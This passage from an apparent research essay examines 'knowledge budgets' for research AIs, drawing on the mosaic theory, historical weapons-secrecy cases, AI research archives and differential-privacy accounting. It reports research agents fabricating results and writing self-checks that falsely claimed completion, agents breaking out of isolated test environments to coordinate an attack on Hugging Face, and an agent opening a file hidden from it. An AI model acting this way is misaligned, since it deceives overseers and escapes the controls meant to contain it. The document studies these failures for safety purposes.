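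The greatest difference is that nobody controls nature the way a hospital controls its records. The hospital can decide how precisely to answer a question, and it can refuse further questions. If a research AI withholds a measurement, another laboratory can make the same measurement and get an exact answer.

Even if every laboratory agreed to add noise, readers could remove most of it by averaging the reports. The error in an average of $n$ independent reports shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred reports that are each wrong by about 10 units have an average that is wrong by about 1. A hospital can prevent this by limiting how many answers it gives, but laboratories that don't know about one another can't enforce such a limit.

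An author who leaves out details may delay others, but only until someone else supplies them, which may already have happened in another field.

### A result that nobody had noticed

Dwork's theorem leaves open how often innocent findings combine in practice. The best-known evidence comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, who in 1986 found a medical hypothesis spread across two sets of published papers.

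Raynaud's disease causes the blood vessels in the fingers to narrow too much in the cold. Some papers reported that patients with the disease had abnormally thick blood. Papers on diet reported that a component of fish oil makes blood less thick. The two sets of papers had other connections of this kind but did not cite each other. Swanson read both and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which nobody had proposed in print. He called such a finding "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that he was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician.

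Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College soon reported a clinical trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In the trial, 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. The researchers cooled the patients' fingers and timed how long the blood flow took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Swanson cited the trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989).

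The benefit appeared only in patients with the primary form of the disease, which is not caused by another illness. At the start, the researchers could induce an attack in 11 of these patients who took fish oil and nine who took olive oil. They later failed to do so in five of the 11 and one of the nine. The groups were small, and the difference only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. Swanson had drawn a good hypothesis from the published papers, but finding out which patients would benefit took an experiment.

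By 1996, when they published *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser had described seven cases of this kind. In one, Swanson used eleven indirect connections to suggest that a lack of magnesium plays a part in migraine. More than a dozen research groups later reported either that migraine patients had low magnesium or that patients improved after taking it. Two other cases concerned Alzheimer's disease and came from fields that already cited each other, so separation between fields is not the only reason people miss a connection. Swanson and Smalheiser caution that such a connection is a lead to investigate and proves nothing by itself.

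They also argue that such connections multiply faster than the literature. Scientists cope with growth by dividing into specialties small enough for one person to follow. But $n$ specialties form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the number of specialties from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might hold a connection, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. This count excludes connections among three or more specialties.

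Most of those pairs lead nowhere, which makes the valuable ones hard to find. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a later computer search for indirect links to Raynaud's disease. When the program ranked candidates by how many connections they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th, and it came 1,512th on a more elaborate measure. Someone working down either list would have had to consider more than a thousand other suggestions first. In the search on migraine, magnesium ranked higher, but still only 166th and 458th.

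Research AIs may well shorten that search. They can read far more papers than a person can and check weak candidates that a human expert would not have time for. A knowledge budget therefore has to include more than new experiments and proofs. An AI that only reads published papers and points out a connection between two of them may supply the last missing piece of a forbidden result.

### Weapons and the open literature

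In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with modest resources could design a nuclear weapon from public information. The participants, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, were physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They could read anything in the open literature but nothing classified.

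The experiment ended in 1967 with a design on paper. Censors removed much of the laboratory's assessment before releasing it, but the remaining text indicates that its experts considered the design credible. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes the participants' account of their work. The laboratory marked the report as Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, although the participants had started from public sources.

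The experiment is weaker evidence about public knowledge than it might seem. When the participants wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and weapons experts at the laboratory told them what the outcome would have been. An outside group would have had to run such tests itself. The participants also had excellent training and colleagues who worked full-time in related areas of physics. Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test whether they could obtain materials or manufacture parts.

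Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue more generally, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), that making such weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgment that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Most later weapons programs took longer than the first, even though far more was public by then. Political and economic obstacles may explain some of the delay, but the comparison suggests that a group with the right documents can still be far from a working weapon.

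The remaining distance to a forbidden result therefore depends on the type of result. A complete set of papers may be all that anyone needs to reach a theorem, but a device or laboratory technique also requires skills that no paper supplies. A knowledge budget that counts only published findings will make such a device or technique look closer than it is.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on public documents, interviews and visits to factories, without any access to classified material. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret whoever produces it.

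In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against the article in March 1979. He accepted that some of the information was already public, but thought the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. He was concerned that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster by showing which approaches to avoid, though he didn't think it was a set of instructions for building one. In the terms used here, he asked how much the article would reduce the remaining distance, and he counted the work of combining public facts as part of that distance.

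The case ended without a ruling on appeal. While it was in progress, a researcher found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos, where officials had placed them by mistake. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that covered much of the same ground as Morland's article. An injunction against Morland had little value once another author had reached a similar result, and the government dropped the suit. The magazine published the article in its November issue.

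The episode also gives some support to doubts about knowledge gained only from reading. Morland published a correction the following month because he had learned that part of his explanation was wrong. He had worked out enough for the government to go to court, but he had no way to test his conclusions.

### Secrets made of public pieces

President Barack Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets US officials classify a collection of facts even when every fact in it is unclassified, a practice known as classification by compilation. Under section 1.7(e), the collection must reveal an additional association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that association or relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification. For example, a list of delivery dates and a list of suppliers might each be harmless but together show when a secret program began.

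This is the closest existing law comes to recognizing that findings can be complementary. If the correction term from the chain rule is positive and large, officials may protect the combination without treating each part as secret. But the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't allow officials to classify a connection that a private researcher finds between two published papers. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

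Officials sometimes withhold the separate items too. They justify this with the mosaic theory, which holds that an adversary can assemble many harmless pieces of information into a damaging picture. US agencies have used it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department refused to name hundreds of people it had detained. It argued that a full list could help terrorists work out the course of the investigation, and in 2003 a federal appeals court agreed.

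David Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), accepts that the mosaic theory is basically sound but objects to how agencies and courts have used it. An agency can claim that a document that is harmless on its own would become harmful when combined with other, unspecified information, and nobody outside the agency can show that the claim is false. Because the argument can apply to almost any document, officials can easily use it to withhold too much or to hide something embarrassing. Courts had usually deferred to agencies on such claims, and Pozen argues that judges should examine them more closely.

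Dwork's theorem strengthens his objection. Since some piece of auxiliary information could turn almost any useful release into a disclosure, a document isn't unusual just because it might combine with something else. An AI that withheld every finding on this ground would publish almost nothing useful. Under a workable rule, the AI would have to identify the other pieces, where readers could find them, and how much work would remain once readers had them all.

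To justify withholding a finding, an AI or its developer would have to describe how the finding completes a route to a forbidden result, and a description good enough to convince a skeptical reviewer would also guide anyone who wanted to follow that route. Judges in secrecy cases can read such evidence in private. A research community that wanted to check its AIs' decisions would need reviewers who could likewise see the whole route without publishing it.

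## How one AI's findings reach the others

A finding brings other researchers closer to a forbidden result only if it reaches them. One research AI's findings can reach another through an archive built for AIs, ordinary papers, a person who works with several systems, or the data developers use to train later models. The faster findings spread, the sooner a per-agent budget goes out of date.

### Archives built for research AIs

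In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) ran the clearest experiment on sharing findings. They built an archive where automated laboratories posted their papers and searched for one another's. Each laboratory was a team of AI agents in roles such as doctoral student and engineer. The team read papers, planned and ran experiments, and wrote up the results.

The laboratories were given the harmless task of finding better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Without special prompting, the model solved 70.2% of them. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, and before each one it read five of its own earlier papers and five from an ordinary preprint server. With the laboratory's best method, which combines several lines of reasoning according to the model's confidence in each, the model solved 78.2%.

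Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the procedure without giving the agents access to the earlier papers. The agents could still read the outside literature, but their scores leveled off at 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers. The difference between 73.8% and 78.2% is 22 problems out of 500.

Some ideas are easy to trace from one paper to the next. A later paper presented an improved version of a technique called Progressive Confidence Cascade. Two other early techniques, each barely better than the baseline, contributed to a new one that reached 74%. Nobody had told the agents to build on earlier work in this way.

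In the next experiment, three identical laboratories worked at the same time and could read one another's papers as soon as they appeared. Their best method reached 79.8%. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the laboratory working alone needed 23. That seven appears to be per laboratory, so the three had probably written about 21 papers in total. If so, sharing saved a lot of time but very little work. A limit of ten papers per agent would have stopped the lone laboratory well short of 76.2%, but the three sharing laboratories could have reached it without any of them exceeding the limit.

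The final scores are weaker evidence for sharing between laboratories. The sharing laboratories' best method and the lone laboratory's best method differed by only eight problems. The three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4% in three further runs by laboratories working alone. The agents also tested every method on the same 500 problems, so luck may explain some of the improvement, although the lone laboratory's best method also raised scores on three other tests. The three sharing laboratories cost $279.60 in total, compared with $92.00 for the single one, and they sometimes duplicated one another's experiments.

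More seriously, some papers reported results the agents had never obtained. When a program failed, the agents' repair step sometimes deleted the core of the experiment, and the program then printed plausible scores based on random numbers. Schmidgall and Moor reported a score only after people had checked the code and output by hand. Without such checks, an archive would spread false findings as quickly as true ones.

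Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, added peer review to their archive. Agents with different specialties explored data on three groups of cancer patients and chose their own questions. In each round every agent wrote a report, other agents reviewed it without knowing the author, and only the highest-scoring reports entered the archive. The system rediscovered known drivers of cancer, extended work on a known biological pathway and proposed new targets for treatment. Experts rated the findings, but Liu and colleagues stress that these still need laboratory tests. The reviewers scored each report on its evidence, technical rigor, significance and originality, and a dangerous finding could score well on all four.

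Working notes can be enough to pass on what an AI has learned. In *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026), agents based on Opus, one of Anthropic's stronger models, compiled a list of NVIDIA's desktop graphics processors from the web. After each run they recorded what they had learned, producing 54 notes over six runs. Xie then gave the notes to agents based on Sonnet, a weaker model. With the notes, the average share of products Sonnet found rose from 93.1% to 98.6%, its gap with Opus narrowed from 6.6 percentage points to 1.1, and the cost of a run fell from $9.40 to $5.13.

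This evidence comes from a few data-collection runs of a system that Xie alone designed and tested, so it is only suggestive about research. But it points to a problem with basing an agent's budget on its ability. A weaker agent with a small budget might get much further than its ability suggests if it inherits a stronger agent's notes.

Some of Xie's notes were warnings, for example that a certain website blocks automated access. In research, the equivalent is a report that an approach fails. Such a report contains no part of the forbidden result, but it saves the next researcher from trying that approach. The judge in the *Progressive* case was worried about this kind of help. A knowledge budget that counts only successful steps would miss it.

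Keeping agents apart may not prevent them from sharing. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolated environments, but they found a service they could all reach and turned it into an unauthorized message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Xie describes a much smaller case, in which an agent found and opened a file that he had hidden from it.

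### Ordinary papers

Research AIs can read what people publish, so they don't need an archive of their own. Gusev and Bernal Neira usually had their agents collect papers before the research began, and the agents found their problems and methods in them. One of the resulting drafts claims to settle three conjectures that human mathematicians had published. Another claims that a posted analysis of a quantum algorithm fails in two places. The two researchers have since put the whole output, about 1,700 pages, online, so other people's agents can use it the same way.

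AI findings also pass into other researchers' work. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this work "has already inspired further developments", though that is the developer's own account. In another case, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the first two papers on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof take the construction as given and study what it depends on, so other researchers were building on the result before anyone had confirmed it.

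A published result can also help people who use a different method. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the zeros, and the model raised the figure to more than 66%. Someone later reached the same figure another way. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the second proof as independent, so the first may not have contributed to it. But knowing that a result can be reached can encourage others to look for it, as Bostrom warned.

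Partial results can spread without a paper. Quanta Magazine describes how a contributor named van Doorn, working without AI, posted progress on one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems as a comment on a public web page. Another commenter replied the same day.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service. The manuscripts have an open-source license, according to International Business Times's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*,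 so others are free to build on them.

An AI that had compared its findings with the literature on 5 October would have had to repeat the comparison two days later. If any of the manuscripts had supplied part of a forbidden result, everyone would have come closer to that result at the same time, regardless of budget.

A per-agent budget might not have restrained OpenAI's model either. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If each run counts as a separate agent, each agent would have used its budget for about one paper. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

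The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much the release added. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

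Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It also quotes Sutherland, who expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, though some proofs may contain serious errors. Some of the writing is so poor that specialists struggle to follow it, but other AIs may have less trouble.

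Even a Lean proof needs a human check, because it may not match the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team, who found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

The same article describes a result that OpenAI held back. In late October the company announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics, exists in a precise sense. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee is concerned about whether the proof is correct and has not suggested that it is dangerous. Even with the proof private, the announcement gives rivals reason to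 believe that the problem can be solved.

### People who work with several AIs

A person who uses two AI systems can carry findings from one to the other without publishing anything. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who used agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI, could pass ideas from one company's agents to the other's for months before posting any proofs.

Gusev and Bernal Neira made the exchange part of their method. They ran agents from both companies on one machine and had one company's models check work by the other's, since models from different developers are less likely to share errors. Thousands of agents took part over a few weeks. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same use would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices. If each developer had set a budget for its own agents, neither would have counted what the other's agents contributed to the shared notes.

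*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger network for such collaboration. An "agent" in the system can be an AI, a person, a team or a laboratory, and all of them can join the same project. The system records who did each task and what evidence they produced. Adding up contributions across people and AIs would require such records, which most collaborations don't keep.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof also raised the possibility that private work can reach an AI developer through the developer's own product. A researcher who discusses unpublished work with a commercial AI usually sends that work to the developer's computers, and a budget based on published papers would not include it.

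### Training data

Developers train each new model on large amounts of text, much of it public. The model can learn a finding from that text and may later use it without looking it up or being able to name the source.

The evidence for this route is indirect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a projection that training will use up the stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, so developers must already use a large share of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AIs on questions from unpublished papers, partly because a model could have learned the answers to published ones in training. But none of the experiments described here traced a particular finding from one AI, through training, to a discovery by another.

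Findings spread more slowly through training than through an archive, because they reach other AIs only when the next model is trained. This route is also harder to close, since an operator can delete Xie's notes or block access to a website, but a model that learned a finding in training still has it when it works offline. No one can easily list everything a model has learned, so its developer can't be sure how close it already is to a forbidden result.

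### How badly agents build on earlier work

A finding that reaches another AI helps only if that AI can use it well. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors, who graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, scored them two and one out of six and rejected both.

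The agents read the literature only superficially and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and both developers have since released stronger models.

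A larger test includes some of those newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose a follow-up to each of 15 papers and list the conditions a good one must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, given the original paper, its code and its data. None of the 135 attempts met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because the agent's paper didn't match its code or reported numbers inconsistent with the records.

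Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 attempts and found weak self-checking in 58. In one case, an agent planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a checking program based on that schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

Errors like these can slow accumulation a great deal, but how much depends on who checks the work. Suppose a result needs $n$ findings, each built on the one before, and each attempt is honest with probability $p$, independently of the others. If nobody checks, the whole chain is honest with probability

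$$p^n.$$

If someone checks each finding and orders a new attempt whenever one fails, the chain takes on average

$$\frac{n}{p}$$

attempts. Across all nine agents, 21 of 135 attempts passed the honesty check, so $p$ is about 0.16. An unchecked chain of five findings would then be honest about once in 11,000 tries, while a checked one would take about 32 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed on 11 papers out of 15. At that rate the unchecked chain would be honest about 21% of the time and the checked one would take about seven attempts. An honest finding can still be wrong or unimportant, so these figures are optimistic about research quality, but they show how much reliable checking matters.

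Fields where results are easy to check reliably will therefore probably accumulate AI findings fastest. Mathematics is the obvious example, because Lean can check proofs. This may help explain why Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the theoretical work they had checked, while Lee and colleagues found many failures in work that depended on computer experiments. Checking takes longer and costs more in fields that need physical experiments.

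The failure rates may also make agents look less dangerous than they are. Lee and colleagues required each attempt to meet every item on a long list, and 128 of the 135 attempts lacked some required file or record, while only 83 missed the scientific targets. Someone who wanted a forbidden result would not care about a missing log file, and could take one useful idea from a paper that deserved rejection. However, GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts, including its own, so its lead over the other agents may be overstated.

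### Capabilities of a group

So far the concern has been that agents add to one another's findings. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a group of AI systems can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has alone. If so, a developer could test every system separately, find each one safe, and still miss what they can do together.

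AgentRxiv gives this claim limited support. The three laboratories reached 76.2% sooner than the lone one, but the lone laboratory also reached it, so the group's advantage was mainly speed. The comparison between agents that could read earlier papers and agents that couldn't fits the claim better, because those that couldn't stopped improving at a level the others passed. The attack on Hugging Face shows hundreds of agents coordinating on something harmful, but it doesn't rule out that one agent with enough time could have done the same. Speed alone can matter for a forbidden result, since a group that reaches it years earlier leaves less time to prepare.

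None of these experiments tested agents under a research restriction. Schmidgall and Moor told their laboratories to raise a score and gave them no reason to hold anything back. An agent with a knowledge budget would stop at some point, but others would still have the notes, code and failed attempts it had already shared. How far another agent could get with them is unknown.

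## One budget shared by all agents

The obvious repair is a common budget, which is one knowledge budget against which the contributions of all agents count. If agent $i$'s successive pieces of work bring progress of $c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots$, the rule becomes

$$\sum_i \sum_k c_{ik} \le B.$$

With a shared budget, the twelve AIs in the 100-unit example could no longer reach the result by each staying a little under its own cap. Database researchers have worked on a similar problem for years. Several analysts query the same private database, and each answer uses up part of a limit on what all the answers together may reveal about any one person's record. Much of what they have proved carries over to research AIs, though some of it depends on conditions that research doesn't meet.

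### Running totals and stopping rules

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two tools for tracking such a limit. A privacy odometer gives an upper bound on the total privacy loss after each answer, and it doesn't need a budget chosen in advance. A privacy filter starts with a preset budget and stops the analysis before the loss exceeds it. Both guarantees have a small chance of failure, which the operator sets in advance.

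A shared budget is meant to stop work at a set total, so it needs a filter. A community that has not agreed on a cap could still use an odometer to see how quickly the total is rising.

Earlier theorems assumed that the number of questions and the share of the privacy budget each would use were known from the start. Rogers and colleagues point out that analysts don't work that way. In one of their examples, an analyst keeps asking questions as long as the answers stay below some threshold, so nobody can know beforehand how many questions there will be. Research AIs are in the same position because they choose each experiment and its size after seeing the last result.

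Plain addition still works in this setting for both the odometer and the filter. A theorem known as advanced composition can give a smaller total because random losses partly cancel. For 10,000 questions that each have a loss of 0.01, plain addition gives a total of 100, while advanced composition gives about 10.5 if the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss. But an analyst who may stop at any time has many chances to stop at an unlucky moment, so applying the theorem to the losses so far can give a total that is too low.

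Rogers and colleagues built a filter that comes within a constant factor of the tighter total and proved that no odometer can always do as well. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later removed that constant factor. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that a natural stopping rule for a more detailed measure of privacy loss can fail within two steps.

A knowledge budget should probably use plain addition, because the tighter totals rely on random losses cancelling out, and one true finding does not cancel another. The sum is correct only if each finding is measured by how much it adds to everything already in the shared knowledge stock, as the chain rule requires.

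### A table of analysts and data

*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a database system that records who used the budget and on what, which a single total doesn't show. Its central table has a row for each analyst and a column for each protected view of the data, such as the number of employees of each age. Each cell holds the privacy loss to that analyst from that view so far.

The administrator sets a cap on every row, every column and the table as a whole. When an analyst asks a question, the system works out the new loss and rejects the question if that loss would exceed any of the three caps.

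For research AIs, a row could stand for one agent or developer, a column for one line of work, and the cap on the whole table for the shared budget. A cap on a column would stop one line of work from getting too far even when the overall total was low.

The overall total depends on what the analysts could learn by pooling their answers. Suppose analyst $i$'s answers alone cause a privacy loss of up to $\varepsilon_i$. Zhang and He's Theorem 3.2 says that the loss from all the answers together, $\varepsilon_{\text{all}}$, lies in the range

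$$\max_i \varepsilon_i \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \sum_i \varepsilon_i.$$

When analysts pool what they have learned, their joint loss is at least the largest individual loss and at most the sum of all the individual losses. With twelve analysts at 0.5 each, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6. Zhang and He designed their system to reach the lower bound.

### Why answers from one release reveal less

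Suppose Alice may have an answer whose random error has a variance of 4, and Bob, whom the administrator trusts less, may have one with a variance of 9. If the system adds fresh noise for each of them, they can average the two answers, giving more weight to Alice's. The combined error has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9}} \approx 2.8,$$

so together they know more than Alice was supposed to.

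Zhang and He's method avoids this by consulting the data only once, to produce Alice's answer. The system then adds more noise, with a variance of 5, to her answer and gives the result to Bob. His error still has a variance of 9, but his answer is now a noisier copy of hers. If they pool their answers, Bob's adds no information, so the joint loss equals Alice's alone.

The saving applies only within a view. Losses from different views still add up, as in this example with two analysts.

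| | Ages | Salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With separate releases, the system has to count all four cells, for a total of 1.4. With one common release per view, it counts only the largest figure in each column, for a total of 0.9.

If Bob later needs a more accurate answer about ages, which requires a budget of 0.7, the system spends another 0.2 on the common release and derives his new answer from the result. This wastes some of the budget, because a release improved in stages is less accurate than one made all at once with the same total budget. In Zhang and He's tests, common releases gave only a marginal advantage with two analysts, but with six, the system could answer about two to four times as many questions as a version that made separate releases.

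The same reasoning suggests that research AIs jointly reveal less when they all have the same permitted material than when they have different parts of it. In the case of the two sisters, two AIs reveal nothing about the donor if both hold the letter, but they reveal the donor's name if one holds the letter and the other holds the parish register. An operator could therefore limit the joint total by giving every AI the same archive boxes instead of dividing the boxes among them.

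Giving every AI the same material hinders ordinary research, where a team covers more ground by dividing the material. It also protects less than it does in a database. In differential privacy, calculations on a release use none of the privacy budget, because they can't reveal more about the records than the release did. In mathematics, however, calculation is most of the work. Twelve AIs with the same set of papers could still split a long proof into twelve parts, and an AI that connects two of those papers, as Swanson did with fish oil, may add a great deal without seeing any new material. Sharing the same material therefore limits what the AIs can learn from restricted data or experiments, but not what they can work out by reasoning.

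### Recalculating the budget

A common budget also needs a starting figure, which comes from the remaining distance. Suppose the twelve AIs in the earlier example must stop while at least 40 of the 100 units of work remain. They then have 60 units to share, or 5 each. If outside papers contribute 6 units, the AIs have 54, or 4.5 each.

In general, let $d(K)$ be the current remaining distance and $m$ the distance that must remain. The AIs may together contribute a further

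$$B(K) = \max\{0,\; d(K) - m\}.$$

Because $K$ is the current stock, the budget changes whenever the literature advances. The next table continues the example with $m$ fixed at 40.

| Event | Remaining distance | Left for all AIs | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Outside papers add 6 units | 94 | 54 | 4.5 |
| Each AI contributes 3 units | 58 | 18 | 1.5 |
| An outside paper opens a shorter route | 45 | 5 | about 0.4 |
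| Outside papers add 10 units | 35 | 0 | 0 |

By the last row, the AIs have contributed 36 units, well under their initial budget of 60, and they must stop. The distance is 5 units below the intended minimum of 40, and the AIs cannot undo that. A common budget therefore guarantees only that the AIs won't bring the distance below 40 themselves.

Even that guarantee needs an up-to-date figure for the distance. If someone recalculates the budget once a month, and outside papers may use as many as 6 units in that time, the AIs should leave 6 units unused between updates. The right margin is hard to choose. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came out on a single day, and if a release of that size came in a field with a forbidden result, a margin based on the usual monthly rate of publication would be far too small.

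Agents that work at the same time create a similar problem. If 5 units are left and two AIs each begin a project worth 4, both projects look acceptable when they start. Deducting the 4 units from the shared budget before the first project begins prevents this, because the second AI then finds only 1 unit left. If the first project achieves less than expected, the difference can go back into the budget. The deduction must cover the most the project might plausibly achieve, so part of the budget will often be reserved for work that produces nothing.

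### Why the individual caps are not enough

Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Big Bird* that individual caps in databases guarantee less than they seem to, even when the analysts never share their answers. Once there is a common total, individual caps may therefore be a weaker second layer of protection than they appear.

They studied a planned web standard for measuring advertising, described in *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C. A person's browser records which advertisements it has shown. When the person buys something, the browser sends the seller an encrypted report, and a trusted service totals many reports and adds noise before the seller sees the result. The original design relied mainly on a separate privacy budget for each advertiser.

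The trouble is that one advertiser's results can influence the data that another advertiser collects later. Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop both use earlier measurements to decide how much to bid for space on a news site. The winning bid determines which advertisement a reader sees, and that becomes new data for both shops. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that with $n$ other advertisers, the loss to a single advertiser with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can reach

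$$\varepsilon + n\varepsilon'$$

for some positive $\varepsilon'$. The excess can thus grow in proportion to the number of other advertisers. This is a worst case, and the proof constructs an example to reach it, so typical losses may be much smaller.

A budget shared by all advertisers does not have this gap, because anything one advertiser passes to another already counts toward the total. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore rely on the overall budget for privacy and use the individual budgets only to divide it among advertisers. W3C's draft has adopted their approach, though two of them also edit the draft.

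Research AIs also influence one another's data. If one AI reports that a method works, others may choose different experiments. A cap on each agent can help divide the shared budget, but the protection has to come from the cap on the total.

### A unit that nobody has

Differential privacy has a unit of loss, $\varepsilon$, and formulas that connect it to the noise in an answer. An analyst who uses DProvDB states how accurate an answer must be, and the system searches for the smallest privacy loss that achieves that accuracy. No comparable formula gives how much a planned experiment will reduce the remaining distance, so the 60 units in the example are easy to divide only because the example supplies them.

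Overestimating each deduction is a partial answer. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) notes that single-number measures of privacy loss must generally be overestimates for the guarantees to hold. If every deduction is at least as large as the true contribution, the total deducted is at least as large as the true total. Assessors who might be wrong by a factor of two could double every deduction, and the AIs would then stop after 30 units of assessed work instead of 60.

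Doubling a finding's deduction has no effect if the assessor set it at zero, and findings that matter only in combination often look worthless on their own. A minimum deduction for every finding on a sensitive line of research would limit how many the AIs could produce. With a minimum of half a unit, a budget of 60 units would allow at most 120 such findings. This is a crude safeguard, because three findings may be enough to complete a route. For now, a common budget makes most sense where people know the possible routes fairly well and can list the missing steps. Where they don't, the total will depend largely on the assessors' judgment, which may vary widely.

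### Who uses the budget first

When everyone draws on one budget, early users may leave nothing for later ones. Zhang and He worry that an outside researcher with few privileges could use up the whole privacy budget with questions before the organization's own analysts begin. Similarly, the fastest research AI could use up the shared budget on trivial findings and leave none for a medical project that starts a month later.

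Their reply is to give each analyst a share in proportion to a privilege level $l_i$. If the system makes separate releases, analyst $i$'s cap is

$$\frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j} B.$$

If the total is 60 and two analysts have levels 1 and 4, their caps are 12 and 48. With common releases, the largest loss matters rather than the sum, so each cap can be $l_i / l_{\max}$ of the total, which gives 15 and 60. Research AIs that do different work would need the smaller caps because their contributions add up.

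With fixed shares, whatever one agent doesn't use is wasted. Zhang and He raised the individual caps above these shares but kept the overall cap. In one setting, caps at 1.9 times the standard share let the system answer over 15% more questions than caps at 1.3 times, but it scored about 10% lower on their measure of fairness. In the research example, each AI could have a cap of 9.5 units instead of 5 and the total would still stop at 60, but an AI that started late could again find the budget used up.

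The shares also need an owner. If every agent receives one, a developer can get more of the budget by starting more agents, which leaves less for the rest of the field. Total use still stays within the budget, but the shares no longer limit how much one developer can take. Tholoniat and colleagues face the same problem on the web, where anyone can register extra domain names. In their worked example, the overall budget is 4 and each advertiser's is 0.5, so one owner with eight names could use up the whole budget.

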